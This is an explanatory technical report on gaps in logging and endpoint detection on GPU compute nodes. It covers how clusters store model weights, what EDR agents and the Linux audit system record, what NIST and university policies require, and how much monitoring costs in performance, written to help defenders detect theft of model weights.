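# Gaps in logging and endpoint detection on GPU compute nodes

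## GPU nodes and the records a host can keep

A GPU compute node is a server with several graphics processors (GPUs) that runs training or inference jobs as part of a cluster. Training produces an AI model, and inference uses the finished model to answer requests. Both need the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so the owner of a valuable model has good reason to record every person and program that accesses its weights.

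On laptops and office servers, records of a machine's activity usually come from an endpoint agent, which is security software that reports the activity to a central service and can block it. Vendors sell most of these agents as endpoint detection and response (EDR). Linux, the operating system on almost all GPU nodes, also has an audit system in its kernel, the core program that controls files, memory and devices. Gaps in logging arise where a node runs neither, where the settings leave out an event that an investigator later needs, or where the records are lost before anyone reads them.

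### The four zones of a cluster

AI clusters inherit much of their design, and the vocabulary for their parts, from high-performance computing (HPC), the field of supercomputers. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-223, divides an HPC system into four zones. HPCwire's *Top HPC Players Creating New Security Architecture Amid Neglect* (2023) reports that this model was adapted from security measures at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre.

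The access zone holds the machines that face outside networks: login nodes that give users a command line, web portals, and data transfer nodes that move files in and out. The management zone holds the servers administrators use to run the system, including the scheduler, the node images (the prepared operating system and software that a node starts from) and the storage for the whole cluster's logs. The computing zone contains from a few to tens of thousands of compute nodes. A fast network such as InfiniBand connects them to one another and to storage, while an ordinary Ethernet network carries maintenance traffic. The data storage zone holds one or more parallel file systems, which spread files over many servers so that all the nodes can read and write at once, at up to terabytes per second.

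Suppose an engineer wants to resume a training run that stopped. She connects to a login node and submits a job, naming the program and the number of nodes it needs. A scheduler such as Slurm or Kubernetes assigns jobs to nodes, and it starts her program under her account when enough nodes are free. On each node, a Python process loads the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights that often includes training state, and resumes training. The program periodically writes a new checkpoint to storage. When the run ends, she can inspect the results from the login node or move them elsewhere through a data transfer node.

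Now suppose somebody uses her stolen password to submit a job that copies the checkpoint instead of training on it. In both jobs, a process running under her account on a compute node first opens a checkpoint file. The jobs differ in the program that runs and in what the process does next. Whether an investigator can tell them apart depends on what the node recorded.

The zone model also applies to commercial AI clusters, with some adjustment. AWS maps the same four zones onto a cluster of rented machines, and Guo and colleagues offer the model as a conceptual guide rather than a checklist. It fits training better than inference, where customers send requests through a public interface and never log in to the cluster. In both cases, the compute nodes hold the weights. In a later NIST overlay of security controls, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) cite protecting AI models as a reason to secure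 HPC systems.

### Where the weights sit

The lasting copy of a checkpoint usually sits on the parallel file system. Guo and colleagues explain that most such file systems rely on the mounting node's operating system to enforce access control. A rogue machine that mounted the file system would therefore control all the data on it. This arrangement relies heavily on the compute node, because its kernel decides whether the engineer's process may open the checkpoint and is also the natural place to log that it did.

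Copies of files on a parallel file system spread to other storage. These systems slow down as they fill, and some sites delete files beyond a certain age, which pushes users to move what they want to keep into campaign storage (held for years) or an archive (held for decades). Many clusters also put a fast storage layer, called a burst buffer, between the nodes and the file system. Where each node has its own burst buffer, a training program can write checkpoints to the local disk, and the total writing speed grows with the number of nodes. Other nodes have no disk and receive their operating system over the network each time they start.

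To use the weights, the process usually reads the checkpoint into host memory, the server's main memory, and copies it into GPU memory, where the computation happens. A large model does not fit on one GPU, so the software splits it across several, and a single node may hold only part of the weights in memory while the complete checkpoint is in storage. Guo and colleagues warn that data can remain in memory and on GPUs after a job ends, and their remedies include resetting the GPUs and rebooting the node between jobs.

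A record of file opens covers shared storage and the local disk. It does not cover weights already in host or GPU memory, because a process can copy them from there without opening a checkpoint file. Some data transfers also bypass the kernel, so records that depend on the kernel can miss them.

### What an endpoint agent collects

Programs on Linux cannot access files or network connections directly. They send requests to the kernel through system calls, such as the call to open a file, and the kernel carries out or refuses each request. A monitoring agent therefore attaches to the kernel at the points these requests pass through.

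The security firm Outflank reverse engineered several popular endpoint detection agents to learn what they record and how. Its *EDR Internals for macOS and Linux* (2024) reports that nearly all of them collect login attempts, process starts and exits, network traffic, and the opening, changing, creation and deletion of files. Some of the Linux agents also tracked the calls a process uses to change its user or group identity, a common sign that someone has gained higher privileges. Every Linux agent in the study hooked the point in the kernel where a new program starts. To monitor files and network connections, some agents watched system calls and others watched functions deeper inside the kernel.

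Endpoint detection agents on Linux used to need a kernel module to gather events inside the kernel, and a faulty module can crash the whole machine. Newer agents can use eBPF, a Linux feature that lets software load small programs into the kernel, which verifies them before they run. The security company Red Canary says its sensor has two parts, one made up of the eBPF programs that gather events and the other a component that loads those programs and reads what they collect. The agent then converts the events to a standard format and sends them to a central log service, where detection software and analysts examine them. Older kernels lack eBPF or some of its features, so many vendors maintain two or more versions of their Linux agent, according to Outflank.

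In the engineer's case, the agent would report that Python started on a certain node at a certain time, under her account and with a certain command line, and it would report any connection the process then made to an outside address. Whether it would also report that the process opened the checkpoint depends on the product and its settings. Sophos lists file opens among the data its Linux sensor collects by default. Trend Micro lists process starts and network connections under its standard settings but requires a "hypersensitive mode" for file opens. Red Canary counts creation, deletion, renaming and editing as file modification, so a process that only read the checkpoint would leave nothing in that part of its telemetry. These are the vendors' own descriptions, and defaults change between versions, but they show that having an agent on a node does not guarantee that file reads are recorded.

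The volume of events partly explains the reluctance to record file opens. A busy machine opens files far more often than it starts programs, and recording each event uses processor time, network traffic and storage. Microsoft lists lower overhead when monitoring file reads and opens as one reason it moved its Linux agent from the kernel's audit system to eBPF.

### The kernel's own audit system

The Linux audit system predates eBPF-based agents and needs no outside vendor. Administrators load rules into the kernel, which checks activity against them and sends each match to the audit daemon, a background program that writes it to a log file on the machine. Administrators have to decide in advance, rule by rule, which events matter, whereas an agent comes with its vendor's choices.

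Red Hat's Linux guide *Auditing the system* explains the records from one event, in which a user tries to display a protected configuration file and the kernel refuses. Because a rule covers that file, the audit system writes four records, linked by a shared time stamp and serial number. Together they contain the system call and its failure, the program and its full command line, the process and its parent, the user's identity, the working directory, and the file's path, owner and permissions. With a similar rule on the checkpoint directory, the engineer's restart would produce the same fields, but with a successful result and Python as the program. If the intruder had run a copying program, the records would name that program instead.

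In an audit record, the user ID identifies the account under which a process runs. The login ID is fixed when a person logs in, and every later process in that session inherits it, even after a switch to another account. An investigator can therefore use it to trace activity under an administrator account back to the person who switched to it. The login ID may be less useful on a compute node, because users log in to the login node and the scheduler starts their processes on the compute node. Unless the site's configuration carries the login ID across, the field can be empty, which the audit system represents with a special value.

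An audit file watch also records the opening of a file but not the reads and writes that follow, which would overwhelm the logs, according to Debian's manual for auditctl, the command that loads the audit rules. The kernel checks only the type of access a process requested when it opened the file. An investigator could learn from such a record that a process opened the checkpoint for reading, but not whether it read the first kilobyte or the whole file. An administrator could write a separate rule for the read calls, but would then have to handle the volume of records it produced.

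A node with no audit rules loaded still produces some audit records. Grubb's *audit.rules(7)* (2023), the manual page for the rules, describes hard-wired events, such as logins, that appear whenever auditing is on. These do not include opening a checkpoint. According to the same page, a watch on a directory covers everything below it except other file systems mounted there. A parallel file system is mounted on the node in this way, so an administrator who watches only the parent directory will get no record of an engineer's process opening a checkpoint on it until another rule covers the mounted file system.

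Some agents use the audit system as their source. Red Canary's *Process Telemetry Data Sources* compares the raw audit record of a process with the version its agent sends. The agent adds the machine's name, readable user names, the parent program's name and path, and cryptographic hashes that identify the exact program file. Without the machine's name, it is hard to tell which of thousands of nodes a record came from once it reaches a shared store. Outflank found no product that relied on the audit daemon by default, and suggested poorer performance and conflicts with other software as the likely reasons.

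### Application logs and performance metrics

An application log contains whatever the programmers chose to write. The engineer's training program might log the name of the checkpoint it loaded and the step from which it resumed, and the scheduler's log records her account and the nodes the job used. These lines are often the easiest for a person to read, but some programs don't write them, and an ordinary copy command prints nothing when it succeeds. The intruder's job would appear in the scheduler's log under the engineer's name, but the file it opened might not appear in any of these logs.

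Performance metrics are measurements such as GPU utilisation, temperature, memory use and the rate of data from storage. Operators of GPU clusters collect them to keep expensive hardware busy. When a job loads the checkpoint, a graph might show a burst of reading from storage at 03:10 and GPU memory filling up a little later. In the intruder's case, the burst would appear but the GPUs would stay idle, which could prompt questions. But the graph would contain no file name and probably no user, and reading a large dataset would produce a similar curve. Metrics count as telemetry, like the events from an endpoint agent, so a cluster can send out a great deal of telemetry without recording who opened which file.

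### Failures of recording, retention and response

After a break-in, the statement that an organisation "has no logs" of access to its weights can cover quite different situations.

A recording failure occurs when nothing on the node logs an event. The node image may lack an endpoint agent, the agent's settings may exclude file opens, or the audit rules may not cover the directory. Nobody can create the missing record afterwards, and a search of the records returns the same empty result whether or not an intruder opened a checkpoint.

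A host can lose audit records after creating them. The kernel holds audit events in a queue until the audit daemon collects them, and it discards some when the queue overflows. Grubb's *auditctl* (2014), an older edition of the command's manual, describes a counter of these lost records, so an administrator can at least tell that some are missing. A site can set the kernel to ignore such an error, print a warning, or stop the machine, and the manual suggests the last option for secure environments. Red Hat advises strict sites to keep old log files from being overwritten and to halt the system, or switch it to a single-user maintenance mode, when the log disk fills up. Stopping the machine may be acceptable for an office server, but on a GPU node it could bring down a training job that spans hundreds of machines, so the operator has a strong incentive to accept the loss of records instead.

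A compute node without a disk keeps its own logs in memory or on remote storage. Rebooting between jobs is a sensible way to clear leftover data, but it also erases any logs in memory. Sending records off the node as they are created prevents this loss. Guo and colleagues place log storage for the whole system in the management zone, along with servers that process the logs and alert administrators. The relevant logs can then be forwarded to the organisation's central security monitoring, which may be outside the cluster. Which logs a site should collect first is a policy decision.

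The remaining possibility is a failure of response, in which the record reaches the central store but nobody acts on it. In the checkpoint example, the engineer's account opens checkpoints every time a run restarts, so an alert on every open would soon become noise. A useful alert has to pick out what is odd about the intruder's case, perhaps the unfamiliar copying program or the connection to an outside address that follows. Without such an alert, the theft succeeds, but an investigator who arrives a month later may still find the program, the account and the time, provided the site keeps its records that long. That investigator is much better off than one whose node recorded nothing, although from outside both organisations appear to have missed the same intrusion.

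Evidence about these failures comes from several kinds of source, each with limits. Written policies and surveys show what organisations intend and what their staff report, which may differ from what runs on a given node. Performance measurements show the overhead of monitoring only for the workload and hardware tested. Anyone can inspect machine-learning software to learn what it logs by default, but operators change defaults. Analysis of data paths can establish that a transfer would escape the host's records, but not that an intruder has used one. Incident reports come closest to showing what investigators could find out in practice, though victims decide how much to publish. Tests of alternatives, mainly out-of-band monitoring from hardware or services that the node's operating system does not control, indicate how much of the missing record those alternatives could supply.

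## Written policies and surveys on monitoring compute nodes

Universities and public laboratories publish many of their security rules, which state when an operator may leave monitoring off a compute node. The most detailed guidance for clusters is NIST's overlay for HPC systems, which adapts the institute's general catalogue of security controls to machines built to run large jobs fast.

The draft *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) starts from NIST's moderate baseline of 287 controls and adds one on how many sessions a user can have open at once. It adapts 60 of the 288 to clusters, with extra guidance or discussion for the whole system or for particular zones. The rest apply unchanged, including AU-12, on generating audit records. NIST writes such guidelines for federal information systems, and companies that train AI models can follow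 them voluntarily.

NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* (2017), a news page that is still updated, dates the final overlay to 4 May 2026, nine months after the extended comment period closed. Like the draft, the final version by Guo and colleagues uses the moderate baseline and adapts 60 controls. NIST may still have reworded individual controls after the comments, so a site that relies on the draft's provisions should check them against the 2026 text.

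### Logging priorities in the draft overlay

In AU-2, the control on which events to log, Guo and colleagues advise sites to look for duplicate records. They also allow a site to log fewer events, within tolerable risk, to protect performance. A parallel job creates duplicates by doing the same thing on many machines. If the engineer's training run uses 500 nodes, each can report that Python started under her account, and an investigator loses little if the site keeps one report and a list of the nodes. But the intruder's copying job may run on a single node and produce a single record, which the site would lose if it dropped a whole type of event, such as all file opens on compute nodes.

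The draft also ranks the zones by priority, following advice from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on carrying out a 2021 White House memorandum about investigating cyber incidents. The management zone comes first and the access zone second, while the data storage and computing zones share a lower priority. The wording of AU-3, the control on the content of each record, leaves it unclear whether the storage zone ranks as low as the computing zone, but neither control ranks any zone below the computing zone.

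This order makes sense because an intruder who controls the management zone can control every node, and only the access zone connects directly to outside networks. Compute nodes are numerous and nearly identical, so collecting an extra record from each one takes more resources and usually adds less information. But only the two zones at the bottom of the list hold the weights.

A site that wants to protect model weights can depart from the draft's priority order and still follow its guidance. Guo and colleagues tell sites to add logging in order of priority and to allocate storage and performance "according to the risks that need to be managed through logging". The ranking determines which zones get a limited budget first, but it exempts no zone. If checkpoint theft is an organisation's largest risk, the same guidance supports spending more on logging for the nodes and file systems where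 the theft would happen.

The draft also warns that cutting back records of privileged functions, meaning actions that need administrator rights, may be riskier than summarising or discarding records of other events. The engineer doesn't need those rights to open her own checkpoint, so a site may more readily discard the record of that event. Sites may also keep some logs longer than others, depending on how sensitive and useful the logs are. An operator who considers compute-node logs the least useful could delete them first, and an investigator who arrives a month later would find the login records but no trace of the job's activity.

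Guo and colleagues recommend central logging for every zone, and they call for a particularly swift response to logging failures on systems that include diskless nodes. These nodes have no local persistent storage to hold records until a failed central log service returns, so the central log is close to being the only copy.

### Malicious code, network monitoring and approved software

The draft lets sites tailor SI-3, the control on protection against malicious code, zone by zone if it harms performance or puts the system's mission at risk. An operator could cite this to justify leaving an endpoint agent off compute nodes, but the discussion attached to the control is narrower. Guo and colleagues call real-time scanning of processes the most effective approach. They object to periodic scans of large file systems, which slow storage down and which many nodes may repeat on the same data. That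 objection supports turning off an agent's periodic scans, but not its reports of process starts and network connections.

An operator who uses the permission under SI-3 to remove an endpoint agent loses its records as well as its protection against malicious programs. The records matter more in the stolen-password case, because an ordinary copying program contains no malicious code and a scanner would let it run. A site that removes the agent to improve performance would need to replace its records, perhaps with a small set of kernel audit rules, to satisfy the logging controls that still apply.

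SI-3 relies on malicious-code protection outside the cluster. According to the draft, organisational policy requires users' own computers to have this protection, so that data is scanned before it reaches the cluster. That works for staff with managed laptops. But in the same draft, Guo and colleagues describe HPC user bases as large and diverse, with external users, and note that clusters typically allow connections from outside computers far more freely than an organisation's other systems do. A visiting researcher's laptop belongs to another institution, which may not enforce the same rule.

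Under SI-4, the general control for system monitoring, the draft cautions that large, fast data flows to and from the access zone can overwhelm standard enterprise network tools. Monitoring inside the cluster must also avoid slowing jobs. For traffic that crosses the boundary, Guo and colleagues suggest inspecting a replicated copy so that the original continues at full speed.

The draft is more permissive about which programs may run. Under control CM-7(5), an organisation lists its authorised software and blocks everything else, which is feasible on many office machines. Guo and colleagues say this may be impractical on clusters whose users bring, write or compile their own programs, because the list would need continuous updating. Under CM-11, on user-installed software, people may install what their work requires in their own directories if it needs no special privileges. A related provision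 applies integrity checks, which detect changed files, to system software but not to software that users install.

Intrusions are harder to detect without a list of approved programs. On a machine with a short list, an unknown program is a useful alert. On a research cluster, unknown programs appear every day, so an intruder's copying tool does not stand out. But a company's inference nodes may run the same few programs for months, and nobody compiles code on them. An approved list is much easier to maintain there, and the draft's argument about user-supplied software does not justify going without one.

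### Where security tools fit poorly

In the earlier NIST guide to HPC architecture, Guo and colleagues explain more broadly why operators leave office security products off clusters. They observe that vendors design many enterprise tools for stand-alone devices such as laptops. A forensic tool that preserves disk and memory works well on one server, but they consider it unreasonable to install one on every compute and storage node. Remotely mounted storage can disable some security tools. Vendors often know little about HPC, so security teams write their own substitutes, which may introduce new vulnerabilities and which their organisations sometimes reject.

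According to the same guide, most HPC systems devote their resources to performance rather than to buying and running security tools, and users may value security only as long as it does not slow their work. Guo and colleagues recommend measuring the slowdown that each tool causes and then deciding whether it is acceptable. They also recommend applying different controls to different types of node and building security into a system's design, because add-on tools tend to reduce performance more than measures that come with the software stack.

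### University rules on exemptions

UC San Diego's *SPS Policy on Endpoint Detection and Response (EDR) and Vulnerability Assessment Scanning* requires both measures on the School of Physical Sciences' desktops, laptops, general-purpose servers, public-facing services and any device on the tools' compatibility lists. The school may consider an exemption for a high-performance system if the software degrades its performance. Other candidates for exemption include real-time data acquisition systems and old machines that cannot be upgraded.

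To get an exemption, the researcher or system owner submits a form that justifies the request, describes the effect on performance, reliability or compliance, proposes other safeguards and states how long the exemption should last. A security lead and, where applicable, the head of the unit must approve it. At a minimum, an exempt system should have alternative protections such as network segmentation, logging and restricted access. It should also have manual threat monitoring, an annual review and, where applicable, a private network and firewall. Periodic audits check that exemptions remain valid, and the school can revoke one if the system proves vulnerable or is exploited.

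This policy is stricter than a blanket exemption for compute nodes, but it has two weaknesses. Owners must describe the performance problem on the form, but the form does not specify a test or a threshold, so an owner could obtain an exemption for a suspected slowdown that nobody has measured. The policy also applies only to devices that are compatible with the campus security software, so a GPU node whose kernel the software does not support may fall outside it. In that case, nobody would have to file the form, propose substitutes or return for the annual review.

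The choice of substitute affects what an investigator can learn from an exempt node. Logging is one of the alternative protections, and an exempt node with an audit rule on its checkpoint directory could hold a better record of access to the weights than a node whose agent does not record file opens. If the owner chooses segmentation instead, the node may be hard to reach and still record nothing. A person who monitors such a node by hand has only scheduler records and performance metrics.

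Texas A&M University's *Security Agents Decision Chart* classifies any machine in a data centre or in cloud infrastructure as a server, which includes GPU compute nodes, and servers must run security agents. The chart makes exceptions only for special-purpose devices, such as kiosks and digital signs, on which users cannot install applications. However, the university's guidance for clusters allows compute nodes to go without agents under certain conditions.

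Purdue University's *High Performance Computing (HPC) Security (S-33)* lists collecting and reviewing logs from login nodes, schedulers and management interfaces as a duty, but that item does not mention compute nodes. It also lists monitoring for anomalous activity and supporting later forensic work through logging, retention and preservation of evidence. It does not specify which machines these duties apply to, so staff could interpret them as covering compute nodes.

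### Attackers who do not use the login node

Leaving agents off compute nodes makes most sense if everybody has to pass through a monitored login node first. Access works roughly this way on many clusters. Under the draft overlay, users may reach only the compute nodes that the scheduler has assigned to them and cannot log in to the storage servers. Login nodes are also much easier to protect because they resemble ordinary enterprise servers and general security tools work on them, as Guo and colleagues note in the 2024 guide.

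Even when the intruder does go through the login node, an agent there could record the login with the engineer's password from an unfamiliar address and the command that submitted the job, but not the job opening the checkpoint, because that happened on another machine. An investigator would know that somebody had used her account to run something on a particular node. Unless the storage system kept its own record, the investigator would have to infer from the job's name and timing whether that person read the weights.

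Some attackers never use the login node. Suppose the engineer installs a software package containing malicious code. The code runs on the compute node as part of her training job, with her permissions, and the login node records a normal job submission from her. The 2024 guide warns that users who download outside data or code may unknowingly bring in malicious content. Some sites also run a proxy, a server through which machines on a private network can fetch software from the internet, so a package can reach a compute node without ever being on the login node.

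Users can also start work without a command-line login, through the web portals on many clusters or the network interfaces of container orchestration tools such as Kubernetes. Guo and colleagues stress that operators must isolate and secure these interfaces. An intruder who reached a poorly protected one could start a program on a GPU node directly. The orchestration software might log the request, but only the node could record what the program did afterwards.

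An attack on the management zone would also partly avoid the login node's records. Schedulers run with high privileges because they act on behalf of users, so an intruder who controls one can run jobs under other people's names. NIST's priorities help here because they give the management zone the most detailed logging. The 2024 guide also warns that, depending on configuration, root (the account with full control of a Linux machine) on one compute node may be equivalent to root on every system in the cluster. An intruder could then use an unmonitored node to attack the monitored ones.

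The draft overlay allows connections between nodes under the same identity without repeating the multi-factor authentication done at login. It also treats connections between one user's processes on different compute nodes as authorised internal traffic. Both rules are reasonable for parallel jobs, which could not run if a person had to approve every connection. But they also mean that movement between compute nodes produces few events where the cluster's monitoring is strongest.

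Transfers out of the cluster may also be lightly monitored. Data transfer nodes often use a network design called Science DMZ instead of routing all traffic through a firewall, because firewalls slow large transfers. Copying a checkpoint out of the cluster resembles the transfers these nodes normally handle.

An exemption based on the login node is therefore only as reliable as the operator's assurance that no other route leads to the compute nodes. That assurance needs regular checking because any new portal, proxy or orchestration tool can open another route. The argument for exemption hardly applies to inference clusters, whose customers never log in.

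### Custom node images

Kernel compatibility, like performance, is an obstacle to putting agents on GPU nodes. Operators usually build their own node images, and the parts of an image depend on one another. The GPU driver runs partly inside the kernel and has to match the kernel's version, and the same is often true of the software for the fast network. Guo and colleagues explain that nodes also typically load the parallel file system's client as a kernel module. A routine kernel update can break any of these, so operators keep the kernel and the GPU driver at versions known to work together until they have tested replacements.

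The draft overlay describes why patches may be delayed. A site may have to wait for a vendor's update schedule, and then for other suppliers to update components that depend on the patched one. Jobs in the computing and storage zones may also run for longer than the organisation normally allows for patching. A training run that lasts for weeks is one example.

An endpoint agent has to work with the kernel the operator has pinned. Vendors generally support their agents on a list of Linux distributions and kernel versions, and a kernel that a site has customised or kept for a year may not be on it. On an unsupported kernel, an agent may fail to start or start without some of its functions, and the vendor may decline to help. Agents that use eBPF depend less on the exact kernel version, but they can still be incompatible with some kernels.

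Testing is also expensive. Guo and colleagues observe that few sites can afford a test environment as large as the production system or with the same specialised hardware. An agent that runs well on four test nodes may still cause trouble when several thousand nodes start together and all contact the same central service. Leaving the agent out is the cautious choice for whoever maintains the image, because a failed training run disrupts work immediately, while a missing record causes no problem until somebody needs it.

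Diskless nodes add to the difficulty because an agent that normally keeps its identity, settings or unsent events on a local disk would lose them at every restart. Installers therefore have to build the agent into the image and arrange for it to register again each time, taking care that the central service does not list the same node as hundreds of different machines.

Like routine reboots between jobs, reboots after failed health checks can destroy evidence. Guo and colleagues also recommend checking a node's health at the end of a job, and removing or forcibly rebooting any node that fails. An intrusion can make a node fail this check. The reboot would then wipe any logs in memory, and staff might blame faulty hardware. On nodes with a disk, rebuilding from the image can also erase logs.

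These difficulties are less of a reason to leave a node with no records at all. The Linux audit system normally comes with the kernel, so it doesn't depend on a vendor's support list. An administrator who adds audit rules and log forwarding to an image once will have them on every node that starts from it. Because the nodes share an image, Guo and colleagues advise that scanning one copy of it for vulnerabilities is enough on a diskless system.

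Three of the largest operators, the US national laboratories Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Los Alamos, have adapted standard security requirements to HPC. They worked with the US Defense Information Systems Agency on a Security Technical Implementation Guide for TOSS 4, an HPC operating system. The agency issues these configuration standards mostly for servers and desktops. The 2024 NIST guide mentions the TOSS 4 guide as an exception and calls for a more general library. The TOSS 4 work suggests that standard security requirements can work on a cluster when several wealthy operators share the labour, which is less encouraging for a small AI company with one cluster and a handful of administrators.

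### Environments that researchers manage

In many organisations, only the researchers who use a GPU node know what runs on it. Without asking an administrator, they may install dozens of software packages in their own directories or bring containers, which bundle a program with the libraries and settings it needs. The security staff may then have a complete inventory of the node image but no record of the software that handles the weights.

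Guo and colleagues caution that containers can hide software and that some security auditing tools cannot observe their contents. For example, a tool that lists the packages on the host could miss a vulnerable library inside a container. Monitoring through the kernel works better because containers share the host's kernel, where an agent or audit rule can monitor their system calls. The records may be harder to interpret, because a directory can have a different path inside the container than on the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent on the host cannot follow individual file opens inside it.

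On a shared cluster, researchers normally run their programs without root. The draft overlay recommends this for software that users write, along with some separation between projects. Without root, a researcher can choose what runs on the node but cannot easily turn off an agent that administrators installed.

Rented bare-metal machines remove this separation. The customer gets a whole physical server without the provider's virtualisation layer, and typically has root access and can change the kernel, drivers and security software. A researcher who finds that a security agent interferes with a GPU driver can remove the agent. She may mean no harm and plan to restore it later, but the node stops producing records once it is gone, and an intruder who takes over her account could also remove it.

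The customer is mostly responsible for agents on such a machine. Guo and colleagues explain that, in the shared responsibility model cloud providers use, the provider typically handles physical security and the trustworthiness of the machine up to the hand-off to the customer's operating system image. The customer has to secure the operating system and everything that runs on it. A provider's monitoring may therefore cover its buildings and networks but miss a process that opens a checkpoint. The division varies between providers and services. The provider takes on more in a fully managed service, and the customer has to find out whether anyone records file access and who can obtain the logs.

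Responsibility for monitoring a rented node may also be unclear within the customer's own organisation. Texas A&M's chart includes servers in cloud infrastructure, so being off-site does not exempt a rented machine from the general rule there. At UC San Diego, the researcher or system owner has to apply for any exemption. Both rules depend on somebody telling the security staff about the machine. A team that rents a GPU server for an afternoon can load a checkpoint, run its tests and delete the server before it appears in any inventory. If the rented cluster has a private link to the organisation's internal network, as is common in hybrid arrangements, the unmonitored node may give access to internal systems as well as its own files.

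### How many nodes carry agents

The NIST guidance and the published rules of UC San Diego and Texas A&M do not include a count of GPU nodes that run without an agent. Operators may install agents even where the rules let them leave agents off, and some nodes may lack agents that their organisation requires. The documents also come from a US federal institute and American universities, whose clusters serve many outside researchers. A company that trains commercial models has fewer users and more valuable weights. Its rules may be stricter, or it may have grown too quickly to write any.

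Some evidence indicates that HPC sites monitor their hosts. ShorePoint, a US company with which one of the overlay's authors is affiliated, included host monitoring in slides for a workshop at SC25, the 2025 supercomputing conference. The slides mention two tools, Lintap and Panhandle, that use eBPF to gather detailed events from a host. They also describe practical experience with the kernel's audit system, including that the order of its rules matters and that its overhead varies with the workload. This experience presumably comes from running the software on HPC machines. The slides do not show how many machines were involved or which zones they were in, and login nodes would be the natural place to start.

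*Pragmatic Security Audits* (Walker, Dessouky and Stradling, 2025) describes a method developed during the deployment of a large supercomputer whose owner had to demonstrate compliance with industry standards. Nodes of the same type generally share a configuration, so the team scanned one example of each type. One scan checked for known vulnerabilities, another compared the settings with published security benchmarks, and a third checked for open network ports. In the paper's worked example, three environments with twelve types of node each need 108 scans (3 × 12 × 3), regardless of the number of machines.

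Walker and colleagues list items that a benchmark scan may raise, including the logging of all user and administrator logins, selected auditing, and automated screening of the logs for suspicious events. They also list the removal of unnecessary background programs, and an administrator trying to improve speed could count an endpoint agent as one. Such a scan could show that the compute image contains an agent, but not that the agent is still running on each node or that anyone receives its reports.

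The same paper helps explain why gaps in logging may go unfixed. Each environment produced hundreds of findings. The paper estimates that one engineer can fix about three a week, so a team of two, with one week in four set aside for testing and deployment, can fix 18 a month. Findings are ranked by the average of their scores for impact, exploitability and exposure. In the paper's example, a vulnerability on a compute node scores 5.33, compared with 6.67 on a login node and 5 in a management interface. This formula suits a missing audit rule poorly, because the rule's absence gives an attacker no way in and would score low on exploitability. It could stay near the bottom of the list for a long time while the team fixed flaws that do give attackers access.

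Walker and colleagues treat compute nodes and login nodes as the parts of a system that users touch most, and often the most urgent to secure. NIST's draft ranks compute nodes last for logging. These positions are compatible, because Walker and colleagues are concerned with flaws that let an attacker in, while NIST is concerned with the burden of keeping records. However, a site that followed both could end up with well-patched compute nodes and very little information about what happened on them.

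A survey that asked only whether an agent is installed would count a node as covered even if the agent had stopped or ignored file opens. It would also count a node without an agent as uncovered, even if the node's audit rules recorded every opening of the checkpoint directory and sent the records elsewhere. A useful survey would separately count rented machines, exempt nodes, and nodes that were switched off on the day of the survey. UC San Diego's exception forms would identify some of the exempt nodes at that school, but not the nodes that fall outside its policy because the agent does not support them.

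## Measured performance cost of host monitoring

Operators who leave agents off GPU nodes usually cite performance. NIST's draft allows sites to tailor some controls for that reason, and UC San Diego's exemption form accepts it without requiring a test. Researchers who measure the overhead commonly report either the processor time a collector uses or the extra time the monitored program takes to finish. Neither measurement, taken on one machine, predicts how much a job running on a thousand machines will slow down.

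### Why a training job waits for its slowest node

In synchronous training, the usual method for large models, each GPU calculates how the weights should change based on its share of the work. The GPUs then combine their results in a collective operation, which none of them can complete until all have joined. The next step cannot begin until this operation finishes, so if one node, called a straggler, is 50 milliseconds late, every other node waits 50 milliseconds.

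Tiny delays add up when they recur. Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SysOM-AI* that a job with 1,000 GPUs and 100 ms steps wastes over 70 GPU-hours a day if a single process loses 0.3 ms in every step.

Rare delays are harder to judge. In a hypothetical training job, each step takes 1 second on 1,000 nodes, and each node has a 0.1 percent chance per step of a 50 ms delay, perhaps because its agent has started a periodic scan. A node loses an average of 0.05 ms per step, or 0.005 percent of its time, which an administrator looking at one node would consider negligible.

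The whole job waits whenever any node has a delay. The chance that all 1,000 nodes avoid one in a given step is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent, so 63 percent of steps are delayed. Each delayed step takes 50 ms longer, which adds about 32 ms to the average step and slows the job by about 3.2 percent, more than 600 times the average slowdown per node. With eight GPUs in each node, the job loses about 6,000 GPU-hours a day.

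If each of N nodes has a chance p of a delay of length d in each step of length T, the slowdown is (1 − (1 − p)^N) × d / T. With the values of p, d and T above, the slowdown grows with the number of nodes as follows.

| Nodes | Steps in which some node has a delay | Slowdown of the job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.48% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 5.0% |

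The slowdown levels off at 5 percent because delays that overlap in one step slow the job only once. An operator could therefore reduce it by having the agents on all 1,000 nodes start their scans at the same moment, so that every node's delay falls in the same step. Only 0.1 percent of steps would then take longer, and the slowdown would fall back to 0.005 percent, although each node would do as much monitoring as before.

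The loss in the example depends on step length too. If steps took 10 seconds and each node had as many delays per hour as before, nearly every step would be delayed, but only by about 50 ms, and the loss would be about 0.5 percent. The example also assumes that a pause on the host always holds up the GPUs, but training programs often queue GPU work in advance, and a GPU with enough queued work keeps computing through a short pause.

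### Operating-system noise on ASCI Q

The best-known evidence for this amplification predates GPU clusters. In 2002 a physics program called SAGE took twice as long per cycle as expected on ASCI Q, a new Los Alamos supercomputer with four processors per node. *The Case of the Missing Supercomputer Performance* (Petrini, Kerbyson and Pakin, 2003) traced the loss to operating-system noise, the small, irregular delays caused by background activity on a node.

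SAGE spent over half its time in one collective operation. The team made that operation seven times faster, but the program barely sped up because most of that time was spent waiting. The team then ran a test program that should have taken exactly 1,000 seconds on each processor, and noise added at most 2.5 percent. Noise that small could still explain a twofold slowdown because many of the laboratory's programs compute for only about a millisecond between exchanges, and on thousands of processors some process was nearly always late.

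A finer version of the test, with a million iterations of 1 ms each, revealed the sources. On every node, daemons of the resource manager that allocated nodes to jobs interrupted the program for 15 and 18 ms every 30 seconds. In each group of 32 nodes, one froze for about 335 ms every minute. The team removed about ten daemons from all nodes, including one that serves monitoring data over the network, and made the resource manager's monitoring run half as often. They also confined the heaviest cluster-management daemons to one node per group and stopped running jobs on the two noisiest nodes of each group.

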